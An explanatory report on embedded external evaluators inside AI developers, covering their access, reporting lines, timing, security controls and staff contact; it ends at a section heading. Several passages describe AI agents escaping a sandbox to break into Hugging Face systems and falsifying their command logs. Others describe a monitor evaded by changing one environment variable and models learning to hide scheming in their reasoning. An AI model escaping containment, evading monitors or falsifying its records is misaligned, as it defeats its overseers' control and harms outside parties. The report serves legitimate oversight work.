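# Access and reporting lines for external evaluators inside AI developers

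## What embedded evaluators are and how the practice began

An embedded evaluator is an outside specialist who works inside a company that builds advanced AI models, usually in its offices and on its computers, and assesses how safely the company develops and uses them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might become, carried out the first such assessment in March 2026 at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had each voluntarily agreed to longer arrangements with outside organisations.

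Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. An external evaluator is anyone outside such a company who assesses its models or safety practices. Most external evaluators test models remotely, through a connection the company provides. An embedded evaluator has employee-level access ("employee-like" in most of the original documents). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines this as access to internal systems, staff and nonpublic information comparable to that of employees who conduct similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers, who study whether models do what their developers intend. The comparison to these roles matters because access varies among employees, and an evaluator with only a salesperson's access could check almost nothing.

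A reporting line is the person or body someone formally reports to, who can act on or block what they report. A safety researcher employed by the developer reports to a manager there. An embedded evaluator works for an outside employer but must also give findings (conclusions about a risk, safeguard or practice) to someone at the developer, because only the developer can fix its own systems.

### Why tests from outside reveal little about internal AI use

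Evaluators have mostly tested models through an application programming interface (API), the kind of connection that software customers use. They send the model many tasks and read its responses to learn what it can do and how it tends to behave. The developer may supply a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from during or after training, and sometimes a variant without the usual refusals. METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, both tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.

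Internal AI use is a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, in its research and operations. Developers increasingly give their strongest models safety-critical tasks and parts of AI research. The danger depends partly on the model and partly on its surroundings. An evaluator cannot see those surroundings through an API: which files and machines an AI agent can reach, whether the sandbox meant to isolate the agent actually does so, whether a monitor checks what the agent does, and whether anyone looks at the monitor's alarms.

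In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal test got around limits on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An API test could have shown beforehand that the model was a capable hacker, but not that the sandbox had a way out. Outside testing is still useful because a model with no hacking ability is unlikely to break out, but it measures the danger a model could pose without examining the safeguards.

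Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions placed on those agents, and the alignment of models throughout their training and use. They also expect onsite work to protect secrets better than remote access does, because the developer can control the room and the machine. But evaluators will still come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident. They also take up staff time and may uncover improprieties that lead to lawsuits or bad press. Charnock and colleagues think well-drafted terms can keep these problems manageable, though they were arguing for the practice and had only two short AI engagements to draw on.

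### Four steps from a problem to a remedy

Access by itself fixes nothing. For an embedded evaluator to reduce a risk, four things have to happen in order:

1. The evaluator sees the problem.
2. The evaluator is free to report it.
3. The report reaches someone with the authority to act.
4. That person acts, or the evaluator tells the public that nobody did.

A failure anywhere along this chain can waste the work done before it. An evaluator who can see every system achieves little if the contract forbids them to mention their worst finding, and a frank report is of little use if it stays with the team whose work it criticises. The same is true for the developer's own safety staff, who usually see more than any external evaluator but answer to managers who may have a product to ship.

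While working at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found a bug that left calls to subagents (agents that another agent starts to do part of its task) unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, but such fixes can depend heavily on the developer's goodwill. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's public report describes no formal procedure for cases where Anthropic declines to fix something. They propose one in which a serious finding would go first to a named senior employee, then to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government agency. They acknowledge that a developer that fears a report to the government may refuse to let evaluators in at all, which it can do as long as the practice is voluntary.

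### From outside tests to work inside the companies

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023, according to METR's list of publications (2026). Outside testing in this period took place shortly before a model's release, and governments soon took part. TIME's *Dario Amodei* reports that in 2024 Anthropic gave the British government's AI Safety Institute early access to a version of Claude 3.5 and was the first company to publicly disclose doing so. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that OpenAI promised the institute's American counterpart early access to its next frontier model.

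Critics complained that year that developers hardly used outside evaluators. Stephen Casper and colleagues also objected to the method, arguing in a 2024 paper that black-box access, which lets an auditor query a model but not look inside it, is insufficient for a rigorous audit. In January 2025 METR argued that testing before release is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk, since a model can be dangerous before the public has access to it.

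Written reviews came next. On 28 October 2025 METR published its review of Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. In such a review, the developer writes the argument and shows the reviewer non-public evidence, and the reviewer publishes an opinion on whether the argument holds. METR has since reviewed several more of Anthropic's risk reports, most recently on 5 November 2026. Reviewers learn things they could not learn from testing a model through an API, but they start from the developer's own account of its systems.

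In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming (attacking to find weaknesses) part of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. METR published the work on 26 March. Charnock and colleagues count it as the first embedded assessment at a frontier developer.

The next engagement followed the break-in at Hugging Face. In July and August, METR investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that develops ways to keep AI systems under control even if they do not share their developers' aims. Their staff worked at OpenAI for six days. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and the incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In a separate exercise, one employee from each organisation spent three weeks stress-testing the system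 OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misbehaviour. METR published that work on 22 October.

### The September pledges and the White House accord

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, turned these short visits into a proposal for the whole industry on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to slow the improvement of their models, citing the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI. He proposed three steps, starting with embedded evaluators, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then coordination with authoritarian governments. The evaluators would check from inside that each company was keeping to any agreement to limit how fast it advanced, which Amodei called the key step for making such commitments verifiable.

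Amodei proposed that each frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded third-party evaluators, and he named METR as an example. The team would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the pipelines and processes that train them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now", and he asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Nolan (2026) reported the pledge in Fortune that day, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

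Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X, also on 12 September. He agreed on the need to pace the frontier, called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Charnock and colleagues record both Altman and Amodei as committed to hosting evaluators, but only Amodei as committed to an ongoing arrangement. They also count Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as general supporters. Musk's full reply to the essay was "Dario is right", as quoted in Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

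Seventeen days later, on 29 September, President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. They set out four layers of "controls and audits", quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

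- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone remedies any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended;
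- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and from the auditors and evaluators, and ensures that the company remedies the problems they identify.

The accord is weaker on access than the pledges of 12 September. Its passage on external auditors mentions neither employee-level access nor work inside the company, so a developer could satisfy it with a much more distant review. The accord is more definite on reporting lines. Its signatories chose a recipient with authority over management for the evaluators' reports, whereas Amodei named no recipient when he listed his first step.

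How firmly the signatories bound themselves is debatable. A writer who had negotiated binding agreements for the US committee that screens foreign investment criticized the wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers, and they use "will" only when promising to meet regularly about standards and best practices. Their closing lines are firmer, describing their companies as committed to the controls and audits whether or not the law requires them. But nobody can enforce that commitment. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that there are no penalties, supervising agency, named auditors or technical standards for what an auditor must test. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the signatories acknowledged that it might make sense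 to turn the steps into law over time.

### The first longer arrangements

By early October Anthropic had named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic acknowledged then that nobody had settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

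On 15 October Anthropic announced employee-level access for a team of six from METR. Security professionals quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* disagreed about how useful this was. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security hoped it would become standard across the industry. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thought it was better than nothing but that six people could not audit a frontier developer. He expected a small team that also designs its own tests to leave unread many of the documents that employee-level access makes available. If so, lack of time would limit how useful the access is.

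OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November, for what it called a first phase. The other three were Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions; Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, and Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals, chiefly to monitor and debug training runs.

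Whether this keeps Altman's promise is in dispute. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of partners but concluded that the terms fall short of the promise. OpenAI offered assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs, and presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning the pledge of 12 September. The complaint about access seems right. Employee-level access, as Charnock and colleagues define it, can be limited to what is relevant to the evaluators' task, but "some of the same" resources is less than what staff doing similar work have. The four-month term is harder to hold against OpenAI, because Altman, unlike Amodei, had not clearly promised a continuing presence. The agreements look adequate under the accord, which makes a looser demand for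 an external auditor or evaluator.

Later rules may specify what the promises left vague. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he listed them among five elements he would like to see in AI legislation. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already have qualified independent evaluators conduct model evaluations, and an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. As Charnock and colleagues summarise these requirements, neither obliges a developer to let evaluators work inside the company.

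## What evaluators can see, for how long, and who decides

Hosting evaluators is voluntary, so each developer negotiates access separately with each evaluator. The agreements of autumn 2026 vary widely. At Anthropic, six METR employees can use roughly the same internal systems as the company's risk assessors. At OpenAI, Transluce has six weeks of access to a few models and a selection of the company's tests and records.

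### Systems, staff and documents

An embedded evaluator can gather evidence through three channels, which Charnock and colleagues call infrastructure, personnel and documentation. Infrastructure means the developer's working systems, such as its monitors, sandboxes and training environments.

An evaluator with access to a developer's infrastructure can test a safeguard by attacking it. METR did this at Anthropic in March and found that the company's monitoring covered only activity labelled as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An agent could change the label and avoid the monitor by changing one environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it runs). METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The flaw came from how the labelling and monitoring interacted, so someone who tested only the monitor could have missed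 it. A developer could build a copy of its systems for a remote evaluator to test, but the evaluator would struggle to confirm that the copy matched the original, which changes constantly.

Access to training systems matters because a model's behaviour can change between checkpoints. A tendency to scheme, or covertly pursue unintended goals, may grow during training and then become hidden if the model learns to phrase its reasoning innocently. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 model in which the rate at which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. An evaluator with only the finished model could not have observed that rise.

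Employees know things that nobody has written down, such as why a filter has an exception or which alarms reviewers tend to ignore. Evaluators can interview them, watch them demonstrate a process, or sit in on meetings and compare how the company makes decisions about an incident with its written procedure. Written questions also help. METR sent a detailed questionnaire to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report* and obtained information missing from their public documents. But employees may censor themselves in front of an outsider or move a sensitive discussion to a channel the evaluator cannot read.

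Documents cover a longer period than a visit, so evaluators can learn from incident logs how a safeguard performed over many months, then decide which systems to attack and whom to interview. They can also check the developer's own evidence by reading its test records. For example, a careful reader would notice if a monitor had a high catch rate because its testers used weak attacks. Developers have legal reasons to be wary of sharing such records, since a court may later demand them. A US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

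Evaluators need documents, access to engineers, and the ability to test systems, because each can mislead on its own. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic from its internal agents. But the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations from which agents attacked Hugging Face. An evaluator who had only the document would have seen the reassuring figure and not the gap. To find the gap, an evaluator could have asked engineers which activity the figure counted, then sent test traffic from the activity it left out to see whether a monitor caught it.

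Logs can be wrong too. During the Hugging Face attack, agents learned to falsify the record of the commands they ran. METR and Redwood found these techniques in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, and they estimated that around 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. The investigators could not check the transcripts against data from the infrastructure itself because they had no direct access to that data.

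### How much access is enough

Charnock and colleagues turn their definition of employee-level access into a working rule they call access parity. The evaluator starts with the access that comparable staff have. If the evaluator asks for more, the developer provides it unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it shares with the evaluator.

The second half of the rule probably matters more than the first. Evaluators cannot list in advance every document they will need, because they do not know which documents exist. If the developer has to justify each refusal, evaluators can follow an unexpected lead without renegotiating the contract. The rule is also compatible with least privilege, the security principle that people get only the access their task requires, so an evaluator who studies agent monitoring would have no claim to sales forecasts.

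In October, METR wrote that people running independent experiments would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions, including training code and simulation tools (quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

Parity guarantees evaluators only as much access as the developer's best-informed safety staff have, which may still be incomplete. If a developer keeps its own risk assessors away from a system, an evaluator with equal access cannot see it either. The definition also allows a comparison with senior alignment researchers, which helps because they usually work closer to training, but a developer could restrict them as well.

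An earlier proposal graded access by what evaluators can do with the model. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without spelling out what that means, and in January 2026 Charnock and other researchers suggested three levels to make it more precise:

- **Black-box access:** evaluators can only query the model, and receive minimal information about it.
- **Grey-box access:** evaluators can also see some of the model's internal data, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and receive substantial background information.
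- **White-box access:** evaluators can examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity, and receive comprehensive information.

These levels suit tests of the model itself, but they measure embedded access poorly because they leave out the model's surroundings. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could query the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, and a version that exposed its raw reasoning. But for information about OpenAI's internal practices, METR relied on the company's updated answers to a questionnaire.

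### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed

Anthropic wants to narrow the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company itself understands, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It is developing three tiers of access, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes as follows:

- **Narrow investigations:** evaluators study a tightly defined question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
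- **Wider information:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.
- **Employee-level access:** evaluators can see roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, with publication rights similar to those in the tier for wider information.

METR has employee-level access. SecureBio is in the tier for narrow investigations and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it may expand SecureBio's access after that review.

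When Anthropic named Accenture as an embedded evaluator in September, it wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that such evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They would observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to staff. A month later, Anthropic said that its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage and had more limited access. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, therefore did not yet have the access that Anthropic had used to define the role.

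The six METR employees have desks, company hardware and access to internal tools. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The team works apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

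Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, meaning the design of the neural network. Each exclusion has an understandable purpose, and each could hide something relevant to risk:

- **Customer data:** the exclusion protects people who never agreed to let METR read their conversations. But some misbehaviour may appear only when a model meets situations that its developers did not test, and many of those situations arise with customers.
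- **Legally privileged material:** companies need to be able to consult their lawyers in confidence. But if lawyers direct the investigation of an incident, some of the best evidence about it could become privileged.
- **Model architecture:** Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. But a new design could give a model more control over its visible reasoning, or let it reason in a form that people cannot read, and either change would weaken monitors that depend on reading that reasoning.

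The restriction on architecture seems the most serious for METR's purposes. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural information, after internal approval, where the stakes justify it. But Anthropic still makes that decision, and METR would first have to know there was something to ask about. Such disputes are common. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

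OpenAI instead gave each of its four assessors a separate subject, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Assessors may receive model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may talk to relevant staff, according to the passages quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No assessor automatically gets all of these.

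The table compares the arrangements at both companies. In Transluce's row, "post-training" means the later stage of training, when developers shape how a model behaves.

| Host and evaluator | Subject | What the evaluator can see | People and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, apart from customer data, privileged material and architecture | Six people; Amodei pledged ongoing access |
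| Anthropic: SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August 2026 risk report | Information for a narrow investigation | Not specified |
| Anthropic: Faculty (Accenture) | Model evaluations, attacks on models, alignment and safeguards | Less than METR | Not specified |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | At first, selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and some researchers | Six people; four months |
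| OpenAI: METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run | Not specified |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Quality and coverage of post-training alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents and some researchers | Six weeks from early December; team size not specified |
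| OpenAI: Goodfire | Model internals, chiefly to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not specified |

Two of the OpenAI engagements may grow. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of the company's monitoring. OpenAI intends it to be broader than the exercise METR and Redwood carried out in the summer, but OpenAI and METR have not yet settled its scope. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, in which Transluce would have access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions.

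### Does an agreed scope break Altman's promise?

Critics of OpenAI's programme object mainly to how little the assessors can see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that their access was very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce, one of the assessors, also describes the access as "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access" in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

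In an announcement quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI said that each engagement begins with an agreed scope and the access needed to study it, under protocols that balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessment. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, said that assessors would receive the tools and models most important for checking key safety claims. The company also told NPR (in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio) that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

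There is a good case for agreeing on a question first. A team with a few weeks or months can easily spend them reading at random, whereas a definite claim tells it which evidence to look for. Apollo had proposed this method itself. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
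2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect reasoning about subversion.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo follows these claims closely, so Apollo largely defined its own assignment. METR can also set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it goes, but only within the selected training run and the agreed access.

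But an investigator can examine a wide range of evidence to test a narrow claim. To test its third claim, about whether a model ever attempted subversion inside OpenAI, Apollo needs to examine activity that the company's monitors did not flag as well as activity that they did. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised access to its monitoring systems and to flagged behaviour. Apollo's ability to test the claim properly will depend on how much unflagged activity it can search, now or in the second stage.

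The contracts also let OpenAI withhold evidence. Mother Jones reports that, under the terms Apollo announced, the company can refuse to provide information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property. The intellectual property exception could cover much of what makes a frontier model interesting. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources.

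OpenAI's point about the lack of standards is weak, because Anthropic had none to follow either when it gave METR employee-level access, and there were none when Altman made his promise. The lack of standards may explain why the first contracts are untidy, but not why Anthropic shares by default while OpenAI selects what to share.

Fixing the scope first may also mean that nobody examines an awkward subject. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, a check Amodei had put first among the evaluators' tasks. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assignment is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and wondering why they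 had to, given Altman's promise. Balesni has reason to be critical of the company, but the published terms are consistent with that account.

OpenAI's reasons therefore support starting with a few well-chosen questions. They do not justify calling the result employee-level access, and OpenAI has avoided calling it that. Transluce did secure one useful protection. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and although OpenAI decides whether to grant it, Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how any refusal affected its conclusions, so readers can at least see some of what was missing.

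### How long evaluators stay, and when they come

A fixed term makes costs predictable, which can persuade a developer to take part. But the parties have to choose its length before the evaluators understand the systems. The Hugging Face investigation was planned for two days and ran for six only because OpenAI agreed to further visits. Evaluators may also avoid a promising lead late in the visit because following it could stop them from finishing their planned work.

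Evaluators' conclusions also go out of date. METR and Redwood's exercise at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August and assessed the monitoring system as it existed on or before the first day, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the exercise, and the public summary described a version that was three months old when the summary appeared on 22 October.

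With a flexible term, evaluators stay until they have completed a set of tests or reached an agreed level of confidence. This gives them time to repeat experiments that go wrong, as many do in practice. But the developer may think the evidence is sufficient when the evaluators want another month, so the contract needs a maximum length or a rule for extensions. As with a fixed term, evaluators miss any changes made after they leave.

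Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because frontier developers change their models and systems quickly. Evaluators who stay can check that a fix still works months later, and they already know the systems when an incident happens. They also cost more and may grow too close to the people they assess. Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff from the same evaluation organisation who do not work at the developer periodically review the findings. Anthropic's separation of the METR team, which stops secrets from spreading, could make this harder because a reviewer from outside the team would be unable to inspect the confidential evidence.

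If evaluators do not stay permanently, someone has to decide when they come. There are four main possibilities, which developers can combine:

| Timing | Advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc, when both sides want it | Easy to arrange, and useful for trying a new kind of assessment | Bad periods, if the developer invites evaluators only when it expects good results |
| Scheduled, for example every three months | Lets evaluators compare results over time and check earlier repairs | Changes between visits, and ordinary conduct if staff prepare for the date |
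| Triggered by an event, such as an incident or a jump in capability | Directs scarce evaluators to moments of higher risk | Events that the developer fails to notice or report, and harm that occurs before the trigger |
| Unannounced | Shows evaluators normal working conditions | Systems that need advance preparation before an outsider can use them safely |

Event triggers depend on the developer's ability to detect trouble. Anthropic, for example, initially failed to notice some of the incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A contract that required a review after every such incident would not have led to one until the company discovered the incident. A trigger based on a change, such as giving agents new permissions, can bring evaluators in earlier, but someone at the developer still has to tell them about the change.

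Unannounced visits are hard for outside evaluators to arrange because security staff have to vet them and prepare devices for them. Evaluators who already have desks and standing access avoid most of this. They could open a monitoring dashboard without telling the team that runs it. Continuous access can therefore offer much of the benefit of a surprise inspection, but only for systems that evaluators can open without asking.

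### What six people can cover

A continuous presence still has to be large enough for the work. Jacob Krell, the security specialist who doubted that six people could audit Anthropic, drew partly on experience auditing large computer systems. Krell told Global Security Mag that two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, and "the rest is sampling error dressed up as assurance." Krell also thought that Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners weakened the company's case, since large banks host whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Krell wants the number of embedded evaluators to grow as models become more capable.

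The record so far partly supports this view. In the three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI, one or two people were enough to find new vulnerabilities. But small teams cannot easily show that no serious faults remain, because that depends on how much they have examined.

If evaluators choose 1,000 agent transcripts at random, read them all correctly and find no misbehaviour, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all transcripts contain any. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one case in the sample. But if the developer's agents generate a million transcripts, as many as 3,000 could still contain misbehaviour. If a capable model hides its misbehaviour, the number could be higher still, because the evaluators would miss some cases in the transcripts they read.

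AI agents can read far more than six people can, but METR and Redwood found their agents unreliable when they used them to study the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators can use their time better by concentrating on the activity that could do the most damage, such as that of agents with access to model weights or the monitoring system. They can also attack a safeguard that covers a whole class of activity instead of reading the activity piece by piece. For example, one successful test by METR exposed the labelling flaw, which could have affected many transcripts.

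Krell is therefore right that six people could not responsibly give a general verdict on Anthropic's safety. They can still give useful answers about particular safeguards if they say what they did not examine. METR has promised that its report will describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

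### Security controls on the evaluators

Developers worry that evaluators will leak secrets, either through carelessness or by taking what they have learned to a rival. This concern is reasonable because METR, for example, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an employee who understood both companies' training methods would know things that either would pay a great deal to learn.

For this reason, developers want evaluators to work on company premises and use company machines. Researchers from METR and Redwood had an escort at OpenAI in the summer, and their OpenAI-issued devices "never left the premises", CNA reports. Other possible controls include background checks, limits on copying, two-factor authentication and logs of everything an evaluator opens. A developer can also screen material before it leaves the building, as research centres that hold confidential health records do.

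These controls can benefit evaluators too. Remote access usually means sending credentials over the internet, and an attacker who stole them could in the worst case copy a model's weights or remove its safeguards. METR reports that earlier in 2026 attackers stole a key it used to query public models, and later systematically probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. It believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident. Developers also have less reason to restrict what evaluators can read on site if evaluators cannot take files away.

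But the developer can use the same controls to watch the evaluator. A log of opened files would show which team an evaluator was investigating, perhaps weeks before the evaluator reached a conclusion. Managers could then quietly repair the problem, prepare their explanation or warn the staff involved. An escort can see which employees talk to the evaluator and hear what they say, which may be enough to discourage an employee with something awkward to report. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could damage the independence of an assessment, or at least people's confidence in it.

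Some controls could also spoil the tests. When evaluators attack a live monitor, the developer may want to prevent disruption by tagging their activity so that staff can ignore the resulting alarms. But if the people who review alarms can see the tag, the evaluators cannot learn whether those people would have responded to a real attack.

Developers can protect their secrets and still leave evaluators some privacy. Charnock and colleagues mention having a third party hold an evaluator's notes in escrow. A developer could also keep activity logs with a small security team that opens them only after an alarm, and bar the teams under assessment from seeing them. Patent cases offer a precedent for letting outsiders read secret material. The other side's reviewers inspect source code on secured computers, cannot remove copies, and have every inspection logged. However, a court sets those rules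 and can settle disputes about them, while an embedded evaluator works under rules that the developer has negotiated and largely enforces. It therefore matters a great deal who at the company can read the logs.

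## How employees pass information to evaluators

Embedded evaluators depend on employees because they cannot request a document they have never heard of. For example, an evaluator could read every incident report at a company without realising that engineers settle most incidents in a chat thread and write reports only about the worst. In an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said that employees "help you find your blind spots".

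When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had to ask how OpenAI had put together the datasets they were analysing, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts to make up for limitations in the first, according to Charnock and colleagues. Evaluators can analyse a dataset flawlessly and still reach the wrong conclusion if they misunderstand where it came from. For example, if engineers left out every run that crashed, the rate of misbehaviour in the remaining runs could be far lower than the rate across all runs.

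Staff also hold opinions they may never have written down. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking alignment researchers whether they expect current techniques to remain reliable over the next three, six and twelve months and, if not, whether replacements will be ready. They also expect employees to disclose more in informal conversation than through formal channels, including concerns they have not raised with management. Charnock and colleagues list such disclosures among the risks to a developer's secrets, but they are also one of the best reasons for an evaluator to work on site.

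### Who learns that a conversation took place

An employee will want to know who else will find out before telling an evaluator anything awkward. That depends on how the employee and the evaluator make contact.

The simplest arrangement is a named liaison, an employee who finds documents for the evaluators and passes their questions to the right engineers. Charnock and colleagues recommend one because it saves time. Managers know that the liaison talks to evaluators, since that is the job, and the liaison learns which colleagues answered which questions. Liaisons also take a personal risk, because they talk to outsiders every day and often have to decide on the spot what they may share. If the evaluators publish something embarrassing, the liaison's colleagues know who helped them. A liaison can also unintentionally narrow an investigation by suggesting only the people who come to mind.

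In an arranged interview, the evaluator meets a particular employee at an agreed time. The liaison and the employee's manager usually know about it, and if a company representative attends or receives the notes, the company also knows what the employee said. Having permission to be there gives the employee some protection against an accusation of leaking, at least while the conversation stays on the agreed subject. Arranged interviews work well for learning how a monitor handles its alarms, but less well for learning that a manager told people to ignore them.

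A private interview keeps what an employee says, and ideally the employee's identity, from the company. Identity is hard to hide in an office because shared calendars and door badges can show who met the evaluators. Evaluators can interview every member of a team so that nobody stands out, but if only three people know a fact, the company can still guess who disclosed it. Employees do not always have even these protections. After OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023 and soon reinstated him, an investigation concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

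With open messaging, evaluators have an account on the company's internal chat system. Employees can write to them without making an appointment, but the company may keep a copy of the messages, so a written complaint can be riskier than a spoken one. Evaluators can also read the channels where staff discuss their work. This is the safest option for staff because no employee is singled out by approaching an outsider. Developers have reason to dislike it, because the same channels can contain personal information and business strategy unrelated to the assessment.

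Evaluators who attend meetings hear things without anyone having to approach them, but everyone in the room knows they are there. An engineer risks little by explaining a routine decision, but more by contradicting a manager in front of an outsider. Evaluators may therefore learn a good deal about how a company makes decisions but much less about who disagreed.

Employees tend to have the least privacy in the channels where they are most clearly permitted to speak. Someone with a serious complaint needs both privacy and clear permission, so evaluators should not rely on a single channel.

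### Anthropic's encouragement and OpenAI's approved list

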